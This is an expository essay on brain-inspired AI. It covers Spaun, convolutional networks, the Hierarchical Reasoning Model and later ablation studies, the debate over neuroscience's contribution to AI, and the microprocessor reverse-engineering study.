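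For longer vectors, each neuron has a preferred direction and fires faster the more closely the vector points that way. Spikes are noisy and firing rates don't rise linearly, so the model needs many neurons and a set of weights that recovers the vector as accurately as possible. Other weights on the same neurons can recover a function of the vector, such as the square of one of its numbers. So the designers can choose a computation and then calculate the connections that carry it out, which Blue Brain's method did not allow.

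Eliasmith calls these vectors semantic pointers, because each is a compressed stand-in for something more detailed, such as the image of a digit. To remember the list 2, 7, the model also has to record the order. It binds each digit to a vector for its position and adds up the results:

memory = TWO ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which shifts the entries of one vector around in a loop and adds the shifted copies together, each multiplied by an entry of the other vector. With four-entry vectors, for example, binding to P1 could shift a vector one place to the right, and binding to P2 could shift it two places. If TWO is (1, 1, −1, −1) and SEVEN is (1, −1, 1, −1), binding TWO to P1 gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) and binding SEVEN to P2 gives (1, −1, 1, −1). The sum of these two results is (0, 0, 2, −2).

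To find the first digit, the model reverses the first shift, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0). It compares this with the vector for each digit by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. TWO scores 4 and SEVEN scores −4, so the first digit is 2. Reversing the second shift gives (2, −2, 0, 0), for which SEVEN scores 4 and TWO scores 0, so the second digit is 7. The memory stays the same size however long the list is, but every added item interferes with the others. This method is a specific, working proposal for variable binding, one of the computations that Marcus, Marblestone and Dean thought a theory of the cortex should explain.

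### Eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) describes Spaun, a model made of connected groups of such neurons, 2.5 million in total. Spaun takes images of 28 by 28 pixels as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. The image of an A followed by a number selects the task. Simulated basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, control how information flows between the model's parts.

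| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Copy the style of a handwritten digit | Examples of the drawings, no accuracy score |
| Recognise a handwritten digit | 94% (people: about 98%) |
| Find the most rewarding of three options | Adapts when the rewards change |
| Repeat a list of digits | Like people, recalls the first and last items best |
| Count on from a number | Reproduces human reaction times |
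| Answer questions about a list | A new prediction about human behaviour |
| Complete a pattern of symbols from examples | Solves the task, no accuracy score |
| Work out the rule in a number puzzle | 88% after adjustment (people: 89%) |

The puzzle score is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure comes from only 5 of the 36 puzzles in a standard intelligence test, and Spaun solved equivalent puzzles made of digits. The list-recall result is better evidence about the brain, because 17 of 22 average scores from human volunteers fell within the range expected from 40 versions of the model. SciTechDaily also reports that when the team removed neurons from Spaun at the rate an ageing brain loses them, its abilities declined in a similar way.

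Spaun falls short of the standard for a working AI system on its individual tasks. Convolutional networks had exceeded 99% accuracy on the same handwritten digits in the 1990s, and a few lines of code can count or repeat a list. Spaun also took hours to simulate one second of activity. Eliasmith and colleagues argued that its main contribution was doing all eight tasks with the same circuitry. That is a reasonable aim for a brain model, but an engineer could build a system that performs the same tasks by connecting a digit recogniser to a few short programs.

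Spaun is nevertheless strong evidence that the number of neurons was not the main obstacle for other simulations. Eliasmith and colleagues cite earlier models with 1 billion and 100 billion neurons, and report that none had shown how its activity could produce a variety of specific behaviours. Spaun did so with 2.5 million neurons because its designers had decided what each group of neurons should compute. More money and computing power could not substitute for that decision. This counts against the view that Blue Brain fell short for lack of resources, but it is only weak evidence about whether a larger budget would help a project that already has a good algorithm.

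### What Spaun learned and what its designers supplied

The designers divided Spaun into parts, chose the operation each part performs, and calculated most of the connection strengths by optimisation before the model ran. Eliasmith and colleagues say that a biologically plausible rule could learn the same strengths, but the designers would still have to decide what each part should learn. The visual system did learn from examples, through standard machine learning techniques for finding compact descriptions of images (Hunsberger, 2015, *How to Train Spaun's Visual System*).

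Once Spaun is running, its connections change in only one of the eight tasks, the choice between three options. A reward strengthens the tendency to choose the option that produced it, and these changes don't harm performance on the other tasks. In the number puzzles, Spaun finds a new rule without changing any connections. When shown 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4, it computes the change from each number to the next and applies it to 4. It can do this because the designers gave it a way to compare vectors and reuse the difference.

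Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledged that Spaun cannot learn completely new tasks. It also can't move its eyes, and its concepts are mostly limited to the digits 0 to 9. They expected that, with more computing power, the same methods could overcome many of the model's limits.

Later versions of Spaun were larger and could do more. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a model with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks, sees in colour and follows general instructions. In a talk called *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith reported that an enlarged version could also sort images into more than 1,000 categories and adjust to changes in how its arm moves. Following instructions is the most promising addition because people can get the model to do more by telling it to combine its existing operations in a new order.

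These gains show that the architecture can be extended, which Blue Brain never demonstrated for any behaviour. But researchers had to design and train the new parts over several years. In a separate thesis from the same laboratory, Hunsberger trained convolutional networks for image recognition with backpropagation, the standard method in AI, and then converted them to spiking neurons with little loss of accuracy. Spaun's architecture specifies where a new skill could go and how it could exchange information with the others, but it needs a more general learning method to acquire that skill without a designer.

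## Cortical ideas inside working AI: convolutional networks and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One discovery about the cortex did lead to working AI on a large scale. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s, descend from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving program from 2025, also performs well for its size, and its designers credited ideas taken from the brain. Other researchers analyzed its components and traced most of its performance to other parts of the method.

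### From cat neurons to ImageNet

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in cats' visual cortex while showing the animals bars and edges. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others, which they called complex cells, responded to such an edge anywhere within a slightly larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions.

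The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, published in 1980. It has three pairs of layers, each a detection layer followed by a pooling layer. In a detection layer, each cell responds to one feature in a small patch, and the program repeats the same detector across the whole image. In a pooling layer, each cell responds if any of several neighbouring detectors for the same feature has responded. The next detection layer responds to combinations of those features, such as two strokes that meet in a corner.

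For example, suppose the detector moves along a row of pixels, subtracts each pixel from the one to its right and ignores negative results, so it responds where dark (0) changes to light (1). The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 0. Pooling keeps the larger number in each pair, which leaves 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the detector gives 1, 0, 0, 0, but pooling again leaves 1, 0, so the next layer receives the same signal. Adaptive resonance theory's basic program does not tolerate small shifts in this way.

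Pooling tolerates only small shifts, since an edge that crosses into the next pair changes the result. That is why the neocognitron pools a little at a time. If it pooled over the whole image at once, it would detect a letter's horizontal and vertical strokes but lose how they join, and it could confuse a T with an L.

Fukushima's learning rule was close to Hebb's. Only the detector that responded most strongly to a patch strengthened its connections to the active inputs. The network could learn common features without labels, but the early layers received no signal about which features would help distinguish a 3 from a 5.

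Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs supplied that information in 1989 by training a similar network with backpropagation. They kept the small repeated detectors and the shrinking layers. The first version shrank the image by moving each detector two pixels at a time, and later versions restored separate pooling layers. Because all copies of a detector shared the same weights, the network's 64,660 connections depended on only 9,760 adjustable numbers. It misread 5% of the handwritten digits in a test set taken from US mail. By the late 1990s, banks were using a commercial system based on these networks to read cheques.

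The 2012 breakthrough came from a much larger version of the same design. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on two graphics processors with 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. More computing power and data clearly mattered a great deal, but the small network of 1989 was already useful on a narrow task, and most of the other cortical systems had no such early success to scale up.

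### What engineers kept and what they discarded

HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio introduced in 1999, was based on the same findings and stayed closer to the biology. It also alternated detection and pooling, and its pooling cells passed on their strongest input. Its first detectors were fixed filters modelled on recordings of simple cells. In later versions, the higher detectors were patches the program had stored from natural photographs, and only the final classifier learned from labels.

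HMAX was a good model of quick human vision. In 2007, Poggio's group asked people whether briefly flashed photographs contained an animal. The people were right about 80% of the time and the model about 82%. But other systems soon recognized objects more accurately. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, an improved version of HMAX from 2006 reached 56% accuracy with 30 training examples of each kind. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus reported 86.5% for a convolutional network that they had first trained on ImageNet.

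The same network scored only 46.5% when trained on Caltech-101 alone, worse than the HMAX-style program. The fixed, biologically inspired features therefore worked better when examples were scarce, while features learned through backpropagation worked better when the dataset was large. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network optimised to recognise objects was also a better model of the brain, predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys' higher visual cortex more accurately than HMAX did.

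Convolutional networks took small local detectors, pooling, and stacked layers of increasingly complex features from the cortex, but not its learning rule. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes backpropagation, which made deeper networks trainable, as not directly based in neuroscience. Sharing exactly the same weights across the visual field is also biologically unrealistic, because the cortex has no known way to copy a change at one synapse to thousands of others.

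Engineers later discarded much of the remaining structure borrowed from the cortex. The vision transformer, which Google researchers published in 2020, lets every patch of an image exchange information with every other patch from the first layer. The standard version has no pooling between layers and no local detectors beyond the initial patches. It was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but slightly more accurate when trained on about 300 million images. The cortical structure had reduced the amount of training data needed, and a sufficiently large dataset could replace it.

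### A fast module and a slow one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) came with much broader claims about the brain. Wang, Li and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones, and gave HRM a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for detailed computation. Both modules are small transformers, with 27 million parameters in total.

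In the standard set-up, the fast module updates its state twice while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, which gives the fast module a new context. The program runs this cycle twice, then reads an answer from the slow module. An outer loop feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares each attempt with the correct answer and adjusts the weights before the next one. It also learns when to stop making attempts.

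HRM trains with a shortened form of backpropagation. Each attempt runs the fast module four times and the slow module twice, and the error signal passes back only through the last run of each. Wang and colleagues argued that this is more plausible for a brain, which would not need to store and replay a whole sequence of past states. The mathematical justification requires the states to have stopped changing by the last run.

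They also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a group of cells' activity varies in:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

If activity varies in two directions, each with a variance of 1, the ratio is (1 + 1)² ÷ (1² + 1²) = 2. If the variances are 3 and 1, it is (3 + 1)² ÷ (3² + 1²) = 1.6. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30. Before training, the two ratios were almost equal, so the difference came from learning. In mice, higher areas also have higher ratios. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is correlational, and they did not test whether the difference between the modules helps HRM solve anything.

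The main test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them.

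### Which part did the work?

A transformer of the same size scored only 21% on ARC-AGI-1, which Wang and colleagues presented as evidence for the new design. But that transformer lacked both the two-speed hierarchy and the outer loop, so the comparison could not show which of them mattered.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* investigated what produced the model's scores. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

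They then put an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters inside the rest of HRM's training method. Without any tuning, it came within about five points of HRM, and the comparison slightly favours HRM because HRM used more computation. The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. When limited to one attempt at test time, a model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

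ARC Prize also found that when HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle. It must already have learned the rule for that code by training on the puzzle's example pairs. Unlike a person, HRM therefore can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training. The rules allow this training because the correct answers stay hidden. When the testers trained HRM only on examples from the puzzles it would face, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%. Its success came mostly from learning individual puzzles, with a modest contribution from general skills.

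Results on Sudoku also counted against the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique also called *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the slow module and doubled the depth of the fast one, and performance stayed about the same. They also let both versions stop when the program estimated that it had finished, instead of always using every attempt as the original did, and this raised accuracy from 55% to over 90%.

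### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, rebuilt HRM as the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network and uses about 7 million parameters on the ARC puzzles. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 awards.

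TRM still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without referring to the brain. One holds the current answer and the other holds working notes. The network revises its notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer. The table shows how changes to this design affected accuracy on the hard Sudokus.

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer | 82.4% |
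| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5% |

The last row most weakens the biological argument. HRM's shortened error signal was supposed to be closer to how the brain learns, but replacing it with backpropagation through a full cycle of notes and answer added 31 points. The mathematical justification has also held up poorly. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's states do not reliably settle as the method assumes and that it tends to "guess" by sticking with the first stable answer it reaches.

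TRM inherited HRM's dependence on puzzle codes and on a vote among predictions for about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), the vote adds about 11 points to TRM's score, and giving TRM the wrong code reduces its score to zero.

Several groups have since tested whether the hierarchy matters. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, used a looped transformer with a single state and reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt per puzzle. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared separate fast and slow modules with a shared one, using the same number of parameters. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation task, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic. Controlling how far the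 state could move in one step and how far back the error signal travelled helped more than the choice between shared and separate modules.

The idea of different speeds has done better than the idea of separate modules. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, gave their program a single state whose channels change at different rates:

new value = (1 − rate) × old value + rate × network's output

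A channel with a rate of 1 copies the latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 moves about 2% of the way towards it. The program reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. With every rate set to 1, it solved 55.0% of the Sudokus. Setting every rate to 1/7 raised this to 81.9%, and spreading the rates from 1 to 1/49 raised it to 91.2%.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudokus |
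|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| Glass and colleagues | 50.0% | 8.3% | 91.2% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 59.5% | 11.7% | 98.4% |

So mixing fast and slow changes added about nine points on Sudoku, which supports one part of HRM's inspiration. Glass and colleagues did not report the same ablation on ARC-AGI. Their explanation also differs from Wang and colleagues' idea of an abstract planner directing a detailed worker. With every rate at 1, the program solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only about half of the new ones, so it was memorising, and slow channels appear to make that harder. Engineers had also used networks with several timescales long before HRM. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) added one more timescale to HRM, TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model and found no consistent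 gain, but the training budget was so small that almost none of the models' answers were fully correct.

Wang and colleagues linked the outer loop to feedback in the cortex, and its repeated corrections to brain rhythms that regulate learning. They gave the stopping rule a biological motivation too. Because they attached an analogy to nearly every part, people could credit some brain idea whichever part turned out to matter. But the Universal Transformer, an engineering design from 2018, already had both a loop and a learned stopping rule. It takes an ablation to show whether an idea improved the program, since the label "brain-inspired" only describes where the designers say the idea came from.

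HRM's record as a working AI system is mixed. It did remarkably well for its size on ARC-AGI-1, although the best systems built on large language models had reached almost 80% by the time TRM appeared. It does worse than ordinary software on Sudoku. Wang and colleagues measured the difficulty of their puzzles with tdoku, a conventional solver, which had to backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle.

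Sapient Intelligence (2026) has since applied the design to language. In May it launched HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters, and said that leading models needed up to 1,000 times as much training text. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注*, reported a score of 84.5 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and a training cost of about $1,500. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the training data as structured public datasets, so the choice of text may account for much of the result. No outside group appears to have published a test of this, which would involve training an ordinary transformer on the same text with the same amount of computation.

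### How much does AI owe to neuroscience?

The argument that AI has taken much from neuroscience starts well before convolutional networks. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical devices, and networks of these devices became the basis of neural network research. Donald Hebb's idea that learning changes the connections between neurons influenced the perceptron, a 1958 machine that learned by adjusting its weights. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls the storage of information in connection strengths a founding principle that AI took from neuroscience. It also credits neuroscience with convolution, pooling, reinforcement learning and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off cells during training. In 2023, a group of neuroscientists and computer scientists went further, calling neuroscience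 an essential driver of progress in AI and arguing for more investment in research that combines the two.

The evidence of influence is weaker for some items on such lists than for others. The Transmitter's article pairs dropout with the unreliability of real synapses, but the main paper on dropout, from 2014, motivated it with a theory about sexual reproduction. A resemblance noticed later is not evidence of influence. The evidence is much better for convolutional networks, because Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel and copied their two types of cell. Even so, an engineer could have reached a similar design without neuroscience, by reasoning that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture.

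The Transmitter's article argues that the two fields have separated. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next as the brain does, once seemed a promising way to process language. Transformers replaced them in 2017 by taking in a whole passage at once and labelling each word with its position. Their central operation, attention, multiplies two sets of activities together, which would be hard for neurons to do, and it has little in common with what psychologists call attention.

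Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, argued in 2024 that AI researchers had taken only loose inspiration from the brain and that most ideas had gone from AI to neuroscience. Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes his explanation that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, because "engineers are paid to solve those problems rather than explain how the brain works". Gershman suggests looking for convergence instead of looking to the brain for inspiration. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, it is probably on the right track, at least for building humanlike intelligence.

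Murray supports this with the example of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something's position from a series of noisy measurements. Rudolf Kálmán, an electrical engineer, published it in 1960. A NASA team planning flights around the Moon extended it because it could update an estimate with each new reading and handle irregular measurements. Cognitive scientists did not find until 1995 that it predicted how people judge the position of their own hand in the dark, and a proposal for a neural circuit followed in 2007.

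Attention is a less clear example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. By Murray's account, neuroscientists proposed something like it in 1998 to model which parts of a scene stand out, and computer scientists reinvented it in 2014 without drawing on that work. They did so because their translation programs had to compress long sentences into a fixed-length list of numbers. Murray thinks that imitating the brain's recurrent connections had held language models back.

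Murray also concedes that nobody has conclusively found either algorithm in the brain, so even these examples do not yet pass Gershman's convergence test. The object-recognition networks that predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons come closer, but they are an awkward case for Gershman because their layout was already based on the cortex.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a contribution. Neuroscience supplied the idea of a network that learns by changing its connections and a good layout for vision, which both mattered enormously, but not backpropagation or the transformer. Hubel and Wiesel's contribution was much narrower than a grand theory of the cortex. They described how two kinds of cell in one visual area respond to edges. The description was specific enough for Fukushima to program, and engineers were free to change whatever didn't work.

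## Which explanation fits which case

Convolutional networks started from a precise and largely correct description of real cells, and later gained a better learning rule and far more computing power. Because they had all of these advantages, their success alone can't show which ones the grand theories lacked. Comparing them with the other cases narrows the possibilities.

In the table, "supported" means the evidence from a case fits the explanation, "weakened" means the evidence counts against it, and "untested" means nobody has run a relevant test. Convolutional networks succeeded, so their entries show whether that success fits the explanation for the other systems' failures.

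| Case | Underspecification | Resources | Benchmark | Wrong theory | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) | Supported: two very different programs from one theory | Weakened: a decade of funding, no catching up | Weakened: lost on a task Numenta chose | Untested: taxi forecasts needed no sequence memory | Weakened: published risky predictions |
| Monty | Supported: geometry filled the gaps | Untested: small staff, no scaling study | Supported: kept old objects where a network forgot them | Untested: no simulated neurons | Supported: very different designs qualify |
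| Predictive coding networks | Weakened: usable equations | Untested: no suitable analogue chip | Untested: no large test on hidden objects | Untested: classifiers reversed the predictions | Weakened: experiments can contradict it |
| Free energy principle (AXIOM) | Supported: no generative model specified | Untested: money ran out before harder games | Untested: no score on outside games | Untested: nothing to refute | Supported: very different programs qualify |
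| Adaptive resonance theory (ART) | Weakened: complete algorithm | Weakened: decades of engineering use | Untested: few comparisons with simpler methods | Untested: common versions omit cortical layers | Untested: engineers tested only the algorithm |
| Recursive cortical network (RCN) | Weakened: complete working model | Weakened: venture capital, then DeepMind | Weakened: lost its lead on CAPTCHAs | Untested: wiring predictions await experiments | Supported: wiring can change to fit findings |
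| Blue Brain | Supported: no function specified | Weakened: supercomputers, no learned task | Untested: no task to score | Weakened: experiments confirmed a prediction | Weakened: no refitting to each experiment |
| Spaun | Supported: designers chose each part's job | Weakened: did more than far larger models | Untested: no contest on breadth | Weakened: recalled lists much as people do | Weakened: new prediction about behaviour |
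| Convolutional networks | Supported: precise enough to program | Supported: compute and data raised accuracy | Weakened: won standard tests | Supported: accurate about real cells | Supported: recordings could have refuted the idea |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | Supported: an ordinary transformer came close | Weakened: a smaller model did better | Weakened: scored well on a public test | Supported: fuller backpropagation helped | Supported: an analogy for nearly every part |

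Six of the ten entries under "wrong theory" are "untested". Builders often left out the claim about the cortex that their program was supposed to test, so the program's score could neither confirm nor refute that claim. A simple count of the entries would be misleading, though, because some rest on much better evidence than others.

### Missing steps and the engineering that fills them

Underspecification fits more cases than any other explanation, but it can't account for all of them. ART and RCN came with complete algorithms and still worked only on a narrow range of tasks, and predictive coding has usable equations but performed worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

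The gaps are also larger for some abilities than for others. Brain scanners are too coarse to show how a circuit works in a living person, and more precise methods can mostly be used only on animals. Neuroscientists therefore know more about vision and movement, which people share with other animals, than about language and complex reasoning. Galois suggests that the lack of mid-level theories of language and complex reasoning may be the main obstacle to creating humanlike AI. Large language models have since become good at both without such theories, so the lack mainly limits people who want to base AI on the brain.

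Successful theories leave out steps too, which is a good objection to this explanation. Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple and complex cells gave engineers no learning rule, so Fukushima and then LeCun had to supply one. A gap does little harm if the part the theory does specify improves the finished program, and researchers can check that by removing that part. The cortical layout of convolutional networks passes this check, because vision transformers, which mostly lack it, need more data. HTM's sequence memory failed it on the taxi forecasts.

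A vague theory also needs engineering before anyone can run it, and the engineering can replace the theory. Monty's programmers turned an idea about maps and movement into matrices, search trees and thousands of scored guesses. The blog Conscious Entities (2012) called Spaun an odd mixture, biologically realistic in some respects and simply designed to work in others. This can happen even to a theory with complete equations. Goemaere and colleagues got deep predictive coding networks to settle quickly by using the calculus behind backpropagation, which many researchers had hoped predictive coding would make unnecessary.

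Once this has happened, it is hard to know what a result means. Supporters can credit the theory if the program does well and blame the engineering if it does badly. Outside researchers resolved this for HRM within a year by replacing its special parts with ordinary ones, but few of the other systems have been tested as thoroughly.

### Money, machines and the choice of test

The best evidence against the resources explanation is that Spaun performed eight tasks, while Blue Brain, with all its supercomputers, performed none.

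Defenders of the resources explanation can reply that convolutional networks once looked limited too. In 2005, they could have seemed suited to reading digits but not to handling ordinary photographs. In 2012, a larger network with more data succeeded on photographs. The comparison is only partly fair, because most of the other cortical systems had no early product like the cheque reader. A lack of resources is still a plausible explanation for Monty, which has had few staff, and for predictive coding, which may need a kind of chip that nobody has built.

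Too little computing power should hurt a system on nearly every test, whereas a system judged on an unsuitable benchmark should beat its rivals on some other tasks. Monty comes closest to the second pattern, because it kept recognising old objects as it learned new ones, while a competing vision transformer forgot the old ones. RCN could learn from a handful of examples, which also seemed to be an advantage, but it didn't last. An ordinary convolutional network later overtook RCN on CAPTCHAs after training on a few hundred examples.

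Sceptics can answer that cortical theorists have chosen their own tests several times. Numenta picked the taxi data and built an anomaly benchmark, and VERSES made ten games. An LSTM did best on the taxi data, and the other two tests didn't show that the cortical part of the program mattered. HRM's good score on ARC Prize's puzzles also weakens the argument that standard benchmarks exclude unusual designs.

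### Wrong theories and flexible ones

HRM also provides the most direct evidence for the wrong-theory explanation. Its designers defended its shortened error signal as more plausible for a brain, but a simplified version of the model did much better with fuller backpropagation. Underspecification can't explain this result, because the designers had specified the shortened signal.

Modern neural networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's account of how neurons connect, which the science historian Matthew Cobb called "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine. Blue Brain, by contrast, made a prediction about real tissue that laboratory experiments confirmed, but engineers could do nothing with the simulation. So accuracy about the brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for working AI, at least at the level of cells and wiring. An accurate account of how the whole cortex learns might be far more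 useful, but no one building AI has had one.

The free energy principle is the clearest case of flexibility, since programs as different as AXIOM and an image classifier can be traced to it. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) lists "everything is free energy minimization" among statements too vague to help neuroscientists. It compares them with the fashion in many fields for using words such as "information" and "entropy" as if they solved every problem, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, criticized in 1956.

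A theory can have one of these faults without the other. HTM made risky predictions but left gaps for programmers to fill. RCN had no such gaps, but it could be reconciled with an awkward finding by moving a computation to another layer of the cortex.

Deep learning is a counterexample to the claim that a flexible theory can't help people build AI systems. "Train a large network to reduce its errors" is compatible with almost any experimental result about the brain. It has still been very useful because it comes with a general procedure for improving a network and a score that shows whether a change helped. Free energy is also a score, but nobody can calculate it without choosing a generative model. Flexibility therefore seems to do most harm when a theory is also underspecified.

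### Could neuroscientists reverse-engineer a computer chip?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better data would fix theories that are vague or wrong. They used a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor, which ran early computers such as the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari Video Game System.

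Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors of a single physical type. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could read the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do for a human brain. They then analysed the data as if they had recorded it from an animal.

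In one experiment, they damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damage to any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damage to any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For 186 others, it stopped only one game. A careless researcher might conclude that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong are specialized for that game.

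Binary arithmetic shows how that mistake could happen. Adding 1 and 1 gives 10, which requires a carry into the next column, while adding 01 and 10 gives 11 without a carry. Suppose that Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 as it starts, and the other two games don't need a carry. A fault in the carry circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong, although any game can use the circuit.

Other standard methods were equally misleading:

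- Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex prefer particular edges. The five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A program that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip physically has only one.
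- A statistical test of which parts influence one another found some real links, but in Pitfall it missed an obvious one from the accumulator to the registers, which are both small stores for numbers.

The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses it to change stored numbers or communicate with the outside world.

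The comparison has limits. A processor is digital and deterministic, and a small team designed it in a few years, while the brain is noisy and evolved. Jonas and Kording also simulated only ten seconds of each game, so many of the chip's functions may have gone unused. They acknowledged that they would have learned much more from the damage if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Neuroscientists try something similar by designing tasks that isolate one ability, though they rarely succeed completely.

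The study is still strong evidence that someone with complete data can miss the algorithm if they don't know what to look for. This helps to explain why theories of the cortex stay underspecified. Jonas and Kording thought a better theory would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that a theory of function was missing. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, a post on Numenta's forum, Subutai wrote that the result was no surprise and that the point had probably been obvious to most people working on HTM. But HTM did start from a theory of function, so having one is not enough.

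Jonas and Kording also doubted that guessing would lead to the right model of the brain. The number of possible models is enormous and the data are limited, so they would be impressed if any existing large-scale theory matched the human brain reasonably well. Researchers may eventually guess the right model and confirm it by experiment if the brain is simple, but they might never do so if it isn't. The Transmitter reported a neuroscientist's view that the field still has no general theory of the brain and "is not delivering."

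One result of the study supports Markram's approach of copying the brain without first understanding it. The simulated chip started the games correctly even though none of the analyses explained how. But the simulation had the exact wiring and a known rule for every transistor, while Blue Brain had to rely on average patterns of connection between much more complicated cells.

### Missing parts outside the cortex

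A correct theory of the cortex might not be enough to build a working AI system, because the cortex works together with the rest of the brain. Galois suggests that AI researchers may have overemphasised the cortex because its fairly regular layers look more like an artificial network than the rest of the brain does. Theoretical neuroscientists have also concentrated on the cortex. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 221 Ann Kennedy* describes the theory of subcortical areas as still a fairly open field. These areas include the hypothalamus, which helps control survival behaviour and motivation.

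Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by Adam Marblestone, describes Steven Byrnes's detailed version of this argument. Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and provides the rewards and other signals that determine what the animal learns. For example, beavers might find picking up sticks rewarding, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns, even if their cortices learn in much the same way.

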